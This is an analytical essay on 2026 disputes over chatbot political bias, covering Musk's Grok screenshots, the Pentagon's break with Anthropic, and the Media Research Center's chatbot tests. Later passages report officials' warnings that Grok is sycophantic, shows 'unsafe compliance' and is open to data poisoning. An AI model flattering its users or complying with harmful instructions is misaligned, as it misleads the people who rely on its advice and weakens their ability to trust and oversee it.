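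If all land has passed through conquest, then perhaps most countries are on stolen land, which is not much of a reason to answer "no" for one of them. The point about changing morals doesn't help with the Black Hills either, because the government broke a treaty it had signed only nine years earlier.

Legal Insurrection's *Land Conquest and the Absurdity of Land Acknowledgement* argues instead that the tribes did not practise land ownership in a legal or practical sense. But that weakens the appeal to treaties and purchases, because if the tribes owned no land, it is hard to see what the United States was buying from them.

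### The cases for "yes" and for a hedged answer

The case for "yes" relies on the ordinary meaning of the word. People call it stealing when someone takes a thing by force, threats or broken promises, and still do if the thief's grandchildren later hold a valid deed. Landymore argues along these lines, citing the killing and displacement of Native Americans and the removals and massacres that continued after independence. Even the Substack essay against land acknowledgments, which disputes who owns the land now, refers to the people "from whom the land was stolen".

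Grist has a good modern example of land that was wrongfully taken but is legally owned. Because of a federal filing error, the state of Washington came to hold more than 90,000 acres inside the Yakama reservation, which Stevens had created with his threats. The tribe has tried for nearly seventy years to get this land back. State officials accept that the situation is unjust and that the land should be returned, but the state holds the deed and wants compensation for the income it would lose.

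An unqualified "yes" is still too broad, because it includes land that native nations sold willingly. It can also sound like an endorsement of the slogan's conclusion about immigration, which needs a separate argument.

A hedged answer can deal with both problems if it specifies what the answer depends on. "It's complex" alone doesn't help someone who wants to learn what happened. A more useful answer might be that the United States took much of its land by force, threats or broken treaties, bought some of it fairly, and now protects the present owners' titles. That is more precise than "yes" or "no" and just as direct. ChatGPT's answer, as Landymore quotes it, comes closest to the historical part of this. Grok's objection to a sweeping slogan was reasonable, but its opening "No" was a misleading summary of the history.

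### Attempts to get the same answer from Grok

Landymore also asked Grok about the US being on stolen land. This time Grok's answer was very different, and close to the ChatGPT answer that Musk had called weak sauce. The answer was that the country "was indeed largely built on lands" that Indigenous peoples had controlled, and that many historians and legal scholars describe the way it acquired much of this land as "theft, coercion, or violation of treaties".

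On the day of Musk's post, X user Andy Bloch replied with his own screenshot of Grok. IBTimes UK reproduces his message, in which he congratulated Musk on "manipulating your AI" and presented a different answer that he said came from "the current version of Grok".

That phrase may point to the simplest explanation, which is that Bloch was using the older model most people still had rather than the beta Musk was promoting. Landymore doesn't specify a version either. Even within one version, Grok's answer can depend on the mode a user selects and on whether the user asks in the app or asks the bot that replies on X, since xAI can give each its own system prompt. Earlier messages in the conversation and the user's saved preferences also affect the answer, and a cropped screenshot might not show them.

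The question's exact wording could also matter, because a small change in phrasing changed Grok's answer in Willison's 2025 experiment. Landymore paraphrases his question instead of quoting it.

Chance also affects the answers, because the software usually draws each word at random, favouring more likely words. If the first word drawn is "No", the words after it will tend to justify a "no". Willison warned in 2025 that the same prompt can produce different results at different times.

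If Musk, Landymore and Bloch had all used the same version of Grok and the same wording, and Grok had a fixed probability $p$ of answering "No", the chance that only Musk would get "No" would be $p(1-p)^2$. That chance is less than 1 percent if Grok answered "No" nine times out of ten, and it reaches its maximum of about 15 percent if Grok did so one time in three. So either Grok was not very consistent or, perhaps more likely, the three did not all use the same version and wording.

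The three attempts don't support even this conclusion. Users who got "No" had little reason to post about it, and Musk may have seen several answers before choosing one.

Bloch's charge of manipulation is plausible given how often xAI had changed Grok's prompt after Musk complained, but another user getting a different answer isn't evidence of it. When Willison found Grok searching for Musk's opinions, he published a link to the whole conversation, including the 10 web pages and 19 posts that Grok had retrieved. Musk published pictures, and xAI's prompt collection was out of date, so outsiders could not use it to check what instructions, if any, had produced the "No".

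## The Pentagon contract dispute and the charge that Anthropic was "woke"

Musk had singled out Anthropic five days before the "stolen land" post. On 12 February the company announced on X that it had raised $30 billion. "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men," Musk replied. He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told Anthropic to fix it. Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* (2026) reproduces the reply, which gives no example of anything Claude had written.

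Musk had joked in January that the most ironic fate for a company named Anthropic would be to turn out misanthropic. He also had a business grievance, as Anthropic had reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude. Musk called this "not good for their karma", but admitted in the same post that Anthropic had "done something special with coding".

### The week of the ultimatum

On Monday 23 February a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. The military uses those systems for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. It had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense officials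 admitted that Claude would be very difficult to replace, and it wasn't clear whether Grok could fully take its place.

That same Monday, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Musk responded that Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion-dollar settlements", as quoted in Republic World's *Elon Musk Accuses Anthropic Of 'Stealing Training Data' Amid Distillation Attack Fears* (2026).

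He was partly right. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one settlement, of $1.5 billion, with authors who had accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Other people online found the company's complaint ironic for much the same reason. But this argument was about copyright and had nothing to do with the Pentagon or political bias.

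On Tuesday Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that military officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use Claude more freely even if Anthropic objected. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and the government normally reserves it for firms from hostile countries. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, publicly gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday.

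Amodei refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military already used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis and planning operations, and that Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. Neither of the excluded uses had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts.

One exception was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's whole life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

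The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to using them now because current models weren't reliable enough. He added that the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work on the problem together.

Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering, responded on X by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

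### Friday 27 February

Musk joined in on Friday, saying "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of Amodei's fiercest rivals, told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic, and he questioned the Pentagon's "threatening" approach.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He wrote that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, according to Politico's *Trump orders all federal agencies to cease using Anthropic* (2026). Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because the military had already built Claude into some of its systems.

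Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* reports that he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose and promised to switch to a "more patriotic service".

Hegseth said the designation barred military contractors from almost any dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that the law covered only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts and that the company would go to court, which it later did. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that its language matched the narrower reading.

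Late on Friday, hours after Hegseth's announcement, Altman posted that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. On Monday a source had told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal".

### The old constitution behind Musk's charge

Musk's line about Western civilisation was a response to Michael, who had drawn attention to an earlier version of Claude's constitution and accused Anthropic of using the constitution to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

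The earlier version dates from May 2023. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) presents it as an alternative to relying on human raters, in which an AI system judged the model's answers against written principles. Anthropic argued that this made the model's values easier to understand and change. Mobile World Live reported at the time that the principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and material from Google's DeepMind lab.

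One group of principles in Claude's constitution encouraged "consideration of non-Western perspectives". Colwell reprints them in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude*. The first told the AI to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience", and the second was nearly the same. Anthropic wanted the list to reflect more than Western views but conceded that the selection still reflected its designers' choices. It also wrote that its long-term goal was not to make its systems "represent a specific ideology".

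The principle is weak evidence of hatred for Western civilisation. It asks a chatbot to avoid offending people in other parts of the world, and Gulf News' *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values* quotes another principle from the same list that opposes torture and slavery. A critic could fairly object that Anthropic singled out non-western audiences for protection, and might also suspect that a model trained this way would excuse practices in other countries that it condemns in Western ones. Supporting that suspicion would require examples of Claude's answers, and Musk's post didn't cite any.

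Anthropic had also replaced the document in January 2026, about five weeks before Michael brought it up. Models it had trained earlier might still show some influence from the old list. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, argues that the constitution played no role in the confrontation, since Anthropic had acknowledged that the document does not govern military deployments. The article is quite critical of Anthropic and treats this gap as a fault.

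### One word for two disputes

In February, critics were still using "woke" to describe both a supplier's limits on military use and a chatbot's political answers. OpenAI's agreement helps separate the two complaints.

If left-leaning answers had disqualified Anthropic, they should have disqualified OpenAI too. Ten days earlier, Musk had included ChatGPT among the chatbots he called "weak sauce", but the Pentagon still signed with OpenAI. It was also negotiating with Google, whose Gemini was in the same group, and a defense official told Axios that the department expected both companies to sign.

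On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth also attacked Anthropic over its contract and its politics. Trump complained that the company was trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth's post, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Michael's posts about Claude's constitution came closest to linking the contract with the chatbot's values.

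The limits on military use don't fully explain the outcome either. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The Decoder wrote that everyone was trying to work out why the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes language from the company's contract, which allows "all lawful purposes". One clause stops the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". If Department policy stopped requiring human control in some case, and no law or regulation required it, this clause would no longer forbid that use. Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on the Pentagon's policy.

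OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The contract passage OpenAI published gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI gave the Pentagon the wording it wanted and relied more on how it would run the models, which left it a good deal of practical control. It would keep the models in the cloud instead of installing them on drones or other devices, operate its own safety filters, and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making, though such systems are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

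This explanation gets weaker after 2 March, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had described this practice four days before the amendment. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may leave some room for argument, but it is close to what Anthropic had asked for.

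According to a person familiar with the talks, the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of the language the company had proposed that week, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside. Better drafting might have settled the disagreement. Personal hostility probably mattered too, since Michael was calling Amodei a liar while Altman was praising the department's "deep respect for safety". The "woke" label may well have reflected how officials felt about Anthropic as a company, but it did not describe a difference between Claude's answers and ChatGPT's that could explain why the Pentagon kept only one of them.

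Musk, unlike the Pentagon, repeatedly brought up Claude's answers. In early March, a user posted a screenshot in which Claude was told to describe white pride and black pride in one word each. It answered "Racism" for white pride and "Empowerment" for black pride. Musk replied "Yes" to a claim that Claude is racist. Blaze News, a conservative outlet, tried the prompts and got the same answers.

This was better evidence than Musk had given on 12 February, because someone else had repeated the test. But white supremacists have long used "white pride" as a slogan, while "black pride" comes from a movement against discrimination, so the two phrases are not equivalent. Claude could not explain that in a one-word answer. Even clear bias here would not help decide whether Anthropic may refuse to let the military use Claude for surveillance.

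### The argument against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's own argument is serious and doesn't depend on calling anyone woke. Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

In a democracy, elected leaders decide how to use force, within laws that Congress writes and courts enforce. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Vague terms also give power to whoever interprets them, and *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says Anthropic's prohibitions were extremely vague.

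A missile-defence system that has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot might well count as fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, and a commander under attack can't stop to ask a software company whether it does. Thayer also worried that Anthropic could put the same pressure on other contractors, such as Palantir, and so affect operations well beyond its own contract. If Anthropic may refuse, a supplier with the opposite politics may too, perhaps during an operation that Anthropic's admirers support. Thayer thought Congress should deal with the surveillance problem.

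The Maduro raid made the worry more concrete. Thayer cites reports that Anthropic had not known about Claude's role and believed this use of Claude might have broken the company's terms. Amodei, however, wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose other contractors. He disagreed about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. Buying Americans' location records is already legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent the surveillance he described. The Pentagon itself also writes some of the rules on autonomous weapons.

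His claim about weapons was technical as well as moral, and a manufacturer is well placed to know where its product fails. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". He wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

The argument against a veto is a good reason to end a contract but a much weaker reason to declare the supplier a danger to national security. If the Pentagon can't accept Anthropic's limits, it can buy from someone else, as Thayer expected it to do. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act made the designation look odder still. As Amodei pointed out, the government was treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security in the same week. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI,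 called the designation "attempted corporate murder". OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, even as it took the work.

### Warnings about Grok and Musk's interest in the outcome

On the day of Trump's order, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that officials in several agencies had raised concerns about Grok. A team at the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, had told senior officials that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The agency's site for trying out AI models displayed xAI's logo but did not offer Grok.

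The National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok during a classified review that Claude and other models did not have. Inside the Pentagon, the team led by Matthew Johnson, the head of responsible AI, had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. People who had reviewed Grok for government use also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

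Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and some of it is old. The NSA did its review in November 2024, before xAI released Grok 3 or Grok 4.20. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. Josh Gruenbaum of the General Services Administration said his agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on schedule, and Parnell said the Pentagon was "excited" to have xAI on board.

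The warning about compliance is harder to dismiss because xAI's own tests of Grok 4.20 with harmful system prompts supported it. A chatbot that readily follows instructions will give a one-word answer when a user demands one, but it could also help an intruder on a classified network. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth on 15 March to ask what testing the department had done and to request a copy of the xAI agreement.

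Musk stood to gain from Anthropic's removal. On the morning of 27 February, his company xAI was the only other company with a signed agreement for classified systems. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press judged in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Trump's order was likely to benefit Grok.

xAI's Pentagon contract, worth at most $200 million, was small change for SpaceX, since their merger had valued the combined company at more than $1 trillion. Hegseth's broad version of the designation could have been worth far more, because it would have forced military contractors to drop Claude, and many of them would have needed a replacement. xAI had that opening to itself for only a few hours before OpenAI signed.

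Musk was attacking Anthropic, a direct competitor, on a social network he owned while the government was deciding whether to drop the company. This doesn't prove that he was insincere. He had been complaining about politically correct chatbots since before xAI had a product to sell.

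## How Fox News and the Media Research Center used the comparisons

On Monday 2 March, the first working day after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude, Fox News published an article about Musk's comparisons. The same day, the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the media for left-wing bias, asked six chatbots about the Pentagon dispute itself. In both cases, someone used a chatbot's opinions to argue about whether the military should use it.

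### The Fox report and the Iran question

The headline on Andrew Miller's article, "Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform", attributed the claim to Musk and his company. An xAI spokesperson told Fox that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model. The article cites no xAI test results to support these claims.

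Besides Musk's posts about stolen land and whether Trump is racist, the article describes a comparison about Iran, which the United States and Israel had begun bombing two days earlier. Someone had asked each chatbot to answer yes or no to whether Trump was "right" to authorize the strike. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude answered that the matter was too nuanced for a yes or no.

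Fox presented this as an example of Grok appearing less "biased". But ChatGPT's "no" was as direct as Grok's "yes", and the difference was that Grok agreed with the president. It's hard to see how anyone could have known the right answer on the third day of a war, and the article quotes none of the chatbots' reasoning.

Katie Miller posted on X that "in times of split second decision making" it was "clear which AI our military should be using", and she called truth-seeking Grok's best feature. Fox identified her as a podcast host and a former adviser to DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk had led. Her husband, Stephen Miller, is Trump's deputy chief of staff. She had also done press work for Musk's AI company, xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 she had used an xAI email address to send journalists a company statement about a permit for its Memphis data centre. It is unclear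 whether she still had any tie to xAI by March, but readers might have weighed her endorsement differently if Fox had mentioned her earlier work for the company.

The end of the article undercuts its headline. Dartmouth College's Polarization Research Lab had ranked Gemini as the least political chatbot, and a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had put Grok a close second to Gemini. Both rankings date from 2025, so neither covered Grok 4.20. Still, they count against the claim by Grok's maker that every other major model is hopelessly "woke", especially as one comes from a conservative source.

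In the Fox article, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's published rules, which tell ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view", and said that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses show detectable political bias. If that figure covers all responses, the rate among political answers could be much higher, because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics. For example, if one conversation in a thousand were political and 5 percent of those answers were biased, the overall rate would be 0.005 percent, which is within OpenAI's figure. Fox also asked Anthropic and Google for comment, but the article includes no reply from either.

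### Six chatbots on whether Hegseth was right

MRC Free Speech America, the group's project on technology companies, asked Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot whether Pete Hegseth was "right to require" AI companies with Department of War contracts to "support all legal U.S. defense programs".

The question's wording favours a yes because it leaves out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the only two uses Anthropic had refused, and makes it sound as if the company had refused to support defence in general.

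Grok's answer began "Yes, Pete Hegseth is right." It called his approach "basic contract logic and national security necessity", and argued that weakening American defence to suit "corporate red lines" would put lives at risk. Claude described "a legitimate tension here between two defensible positions", namely the government's right to use what it buys within the law and a company's right to set conditions. ChatGPT answered that it "depends on the lens". Gemini and Copilot gave both sides, though Copilot began with a quotation calling Hegseth's actions "incoherent". Meta AI only described the news.

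MRC had asked about a contract rule, but the article describes the five chatbots as hedging on "U.S. military readiness" and treating it as nonessential. This change of subject makes declining to pick a side look like disloyalty, or what MRC called "anti-U.S. military bias". A person can want a ready military and still doubt that every supplier must accept every lawful use, as Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who called Anthropic's limits reasonable, evidently did.

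Dan Schneider, who runs the project, went on to say that the government should end contracts with any chatbot that puts "woke ideas before national security or truth", and the article linked this to Trump's executive order on "woke AI". But the order calls for nonpartisan tools, and a hedged answer about a live political dispute is closer to that than an endorsement of the defense secretary is.

Schneider's rule would also have excluded suppliers the Pentagon wanted, because ChatGPT and Gemini had both failed the test. Three days earlier, Hegseth had reposted Altman's announcement that OpenAI's models were going onto the classified network, according to Legal Insurrection's *Trump Orders Government-Wide Break With Anthropic in High-Stakes AI Defense Clash*.

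As further evidence, MRC counted the sources the chatbots cited. The five that hedged together cited 20 "leftist" sources and three right-of-centre ones. MRC grouped PBS, Politico and The Washington Post with the World Socialist Web Site, and it did not publish the full list, so nobody can check its sorting. The imbalance is probably still real, because even if half of the 20 were centrist, left-leaning sources would outnumber right-leaning ones by ten to three.

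But the article gives no count for Grok, so readers can't tell whether Grok's sources were any different. It is also unclear whether the sources produced the answers. Claude listed the Associated Press twice, Fox News once and a left-wing blogger once. Schneider did not give it credit for citing Fox. He said this contrasted sharply with its "absurd fence-sitting response to a question with an obvious answer", which suggests that only a yes would have satisfied him.

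MRC also thought Claude's answer showed its maker's "alignment". The suspicion is fair, since Claude had described a company's right to set conditions as arguably a responsibility, which is roughly Anthropic's position. But MRC did not raise the same suspicion about Grok, which had endorsed terms that xAI had signed and Anthropic had refused.

The article never mentions Musk's screenshots. MRC had been running similar tests long before he posted them, and Grok had not always done well.

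### MRC's other tests

In July 2025, MRC researchers asked seven chatbots to answer in one word whether each of 25 leaders was good at the job. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025), published on MRC's news site, reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI answered "No" for Trump. The other four, including Claude, answered with words like "controversial" or "subjective".

This was a better design than the Hegseth question because using the same wording for many names makes double standards visible. ChatGPT answered "No" for Trump but "complex" for Mao Zedong, and Meta AI answered "No" only for Trump. A one-word limit distorts answers, but it applied equally to Mao, and it's reasonable to ask why Trump got the worse answer.

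In the test, Grok also rated no left-of-centre leader as good, and it tended to favour right-wing leaders abroad and Republican presidents other than Trump.

Three months later, after Trump had helped to negotiate a deal between Israel and Hamas, MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked chatbots whether the media and left-wing activists should stop calling him a fascist and an antisemite. Grok answered "No, not outright" and mentioned Trump's "fascist-adjacent vibes". It drew on PBS, CNN, The Washington Post and Wikipedia, which were similar to the sources MRC later criticized Grok's rivals for using. ChatGPT's answer was the closest to MRC's own view.

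The table compares three of the chatbots across five of MRC's tests.

| Date | Subject | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ranking the last five presidents on antisemitism | Trump best | Trump worst | Not asked |
| July 2025 | Whether Trump is a good president | No | No | Hedged |
| October 2025 | Whether to stop calling Trump a fascist and an antisemite | No, "not outright" | Yes, with conditions | Hedged |
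| March 2026 | Whether Hegseth is right about AI contracts | Yes | Hedged | Hedged |
| October 2026 | Whether Americans should celebrate Free Speech Week | Yes | Yes | Hedged |

Claude hedged each time, but MRC changed how it judged hedging. In July 2025, MRC treated a direct "No" as the evidence of bias and thought Claude, Copilot and Gemini were only trying to avoid appearing biased. By October, MRC considered treating the question as open an "egregious choice" that smeared Trump's voters. A year later, *Leftist AI Models Refuse to Endorse Free Speech Week for Americans* (Ruiz, 2026) called Claude and Gemini "leftist" for not answering yes.

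MRC could correctly reply that hedging is sensible on some questions and evasive on others. Few people would accept "it depends" as an answer about Stalin. But in these tests MRC decided which questions had obvious answers, so the results measure how often a chatbot agrees with MRC. Conservatives may reasonably want to know that, but it isn't a measure of bias.

In May 2026, Fox News featured MRC's campaign in an article. MRC's president, David Bozell, called chatbots "the next phase of media bias". The article described a test of news rather than opinions, in which Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were asked for the latest developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Fox had just reported on his crude old Reddit posts. According to Fox, the three chatbots "largely ignored the controversy", although Fox also reported that ChatGPT had mentioned the posts and Claude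 had cited an earlier Fox story about one of them. Schneider noted that Grok did credit the new Fox report.

He also praised Grok for letting users see its sources while "the rest of the industry remains a black box". But his own researchers had counted the sources of five other chatbots in March, which they could do only because those chatbots listed them.

MRC's strongest result came in September. *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026) reported that ChatGPT rated Trump nine out of ten as a threat to democracy and gave a ten only to Hitler. OpenAI responded that this "shouldn't happen and is not how the model is trained to behave". That admission is much better evidence than MRC's own objection to the answer. It supports conservatives' general complaint about ChatGPT, but not Musk's claim that Grok alone is free of the problem.

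By the autumn, MRC's results no longer set Grok apart. Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI all approved of Free Speech Week. On election day, *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say 'No' to Photo ID* (Ruiz, 2026) reported that only ChatGPT, out of six chatbots, opposed requiring photo ID to vote. Claude and Gemini, like Grok, did not oppose it. Two weeks later MRC again criticised Claude for not giving a definite answer, this time about an election dispute in Alaska.

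### When officials acted on a one-question test

The June 2025 test had consequences outside the media. MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Copilot would not answer.

Within weeks Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, quotes almost exactly the same question but doesn't mention MRC. Bailey argued that the companies might be deceiving consumers by advertising their products as neutral, and he demanded internal records on how they select and filter what their chatbots use. Microsoft received a letter even though Copilot had declined to rank anyone.

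Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that xAI received no letter, although Grok had just called itself "MechaHitler". Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told him that an attorney general can't threaten a consumer-protection case to change how a private company's product ranks the president. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes that Missouri never sued but thinks the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI.

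The Federal Trade Commission later took up the consumer-protection argument. In 2026 it proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may count as fraud. The New Republic thought the proposal sounded reasonable at first, but questioned who would decide what "ideological" means. By MRC's standard, a chatbot's refusal to answer might count as ideological.

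### How widely the comparisons spread

Fox's article spread somewhat beyond conservative media. Attack of the Fanboy, a site best known for video games, retold it almost point by point in *Elon Musk hails Grok 4.20 as the only 'non-woke' AI*, including Katie Miller's post and the rankings that favoured Gemini. The headline mentions critics, but the article quotes none. IBTimes UK also repeated the xAI spokesperson's statement, alongside comments from X users who doubted it.

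Conservative writers covering the contract dispute mostly did not cite the screenshots. Legal Insurrection treated the dispute as being about who controls military AI, and its readers disagreed in the comments about whether Anthropic's limits were reasonable. The Patriot Post's *Why the Pentagon Is at Odds With Anthropic AI* (2026) blamed Amodei's politics, citing his support for Kamala Harris and his description of Trump as a "feudal warlord". George Landrith, who had organised a letter urging Hegseth to cancel the contract, argued in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* that Anthropic was pressing the Pentagon "to stay woke". He called Claude heavily censored but quoted nothing it had written, and based his case on the company's politics and its terms.

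Others on the right disagreed. National Review's *By Barring Anthropic, the Pentagon Shoots America in the Foot* called the supply-chain risk designation "boneheaded" and a gift to China. PJ Media's *How AI Models Are Political Combatants in the Culture Wars* (2026) did discuss Musk's screenshots. It accepted that chatbots reflect their makers' values but still judged Claude "hands down" the best model available.

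PJ Media quotes at length from an essay by the neuroscientist Tim Requarth, who compares the screenshots to interviews with rival job candidates. His explanation is the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see personality and intention in anything that converses with them, named after a simple 1966 chatbot. He argues that once a chatbot sounds like a "woke professor", a disagreement over contract terms can feel personal, and people will accept harsher treatment of its maker. This is speculative as an account of Hegseth's motives, but it explains why a screenshot persuades people more than a contract clause does.

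The broader complaint about left-leaning chatbots continued after the February posts. In August, *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), from the Houston talk-radio station KTRH, relied on a Washington Post test of leading models, which was a much better basis for the complaint than anything Musk had posted.

Critics of the comparisons tended to value what MRC objected to. Landymore wrote that he would rather use a chatbot that sets out the facts and the debate than one that delivers a "moralizing rant". In Defense One, Wirtschafter wrote that Claude comes closest to neutrality when it refuses to take political positions, and complained that the Pentagon had made no effort to nudge Grok in the same direction. Her position also has a weakness, because a chatbot can decline to state an opinion and still favour one side in the facts it selects.

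### Does a chatbot's opinion predict its fitness for war?

Requarth is sceptical of the personality contest but gives the best reason to think so in the passages PJ Media quotes. Commanders need to know that a model won't refuse an instruction mid-mission because of its own moral objections. A chatbot that won't say a strike is right might also refuse to help plan one.

According to National Review, the military relied on Claude to assist its strikes in the Iran war just hours after Trump banned it. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports the same. In the screenshots, Claude had answered that whether those strikes were right was too nuanced for a yes or no, but this evidently did not stop the military from using it to help carry them out. The New Republic's *Pentagon Used Elon Musk's Notoriously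 Bad Grok AI to Bomb Iran* reports that the government later admitted to using Grok in the war as well.

Claude's job also had little to do with split-second decisions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude ran on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

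eWeek's *'Not Woke': Pentagon Embraces Elon Musk's Grok AI Despite Global Backlash* quotes Hegseth's standard for military AI, which was that models be "factually accurate, mission relevant" and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The standard did not require models to agree with Hegseth. Anthropic fell short because its contract ruled out two uses, and it would have fallen short even if Claude had answered yes to MRC.

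A model can be decisive without being accurate. An intelligence analyst is more likely to ask whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher than whether the president was right. If the evidence makes a launcher 60 percent likely, a model that always answers "yes" in such cases will be wrong four times in ten, and the analyst will have no warning. If the model gives the probability instead, the analyst knows to look again. Forced-choice questions about politics have no agreed answer to score against, so they can't show which kind of model the Pentagon is buying.

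Grok's two answers, that Trump was right and that Hegseth was right, could even be a bad sign, because officials had already warned about its readiness to comply. Wilkins's title, *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok*, describes the worry. An adviser that flatters its commanders is dangerous in a war. Two answers are too few to prove flattery, and Grok told MRC that its reasoning wasn't about "any specific administration". MRC could have tested for flattery by asking again with a Democratic defense secretary's name in place of Hegseth's, much as it had varied the names in July 2025.

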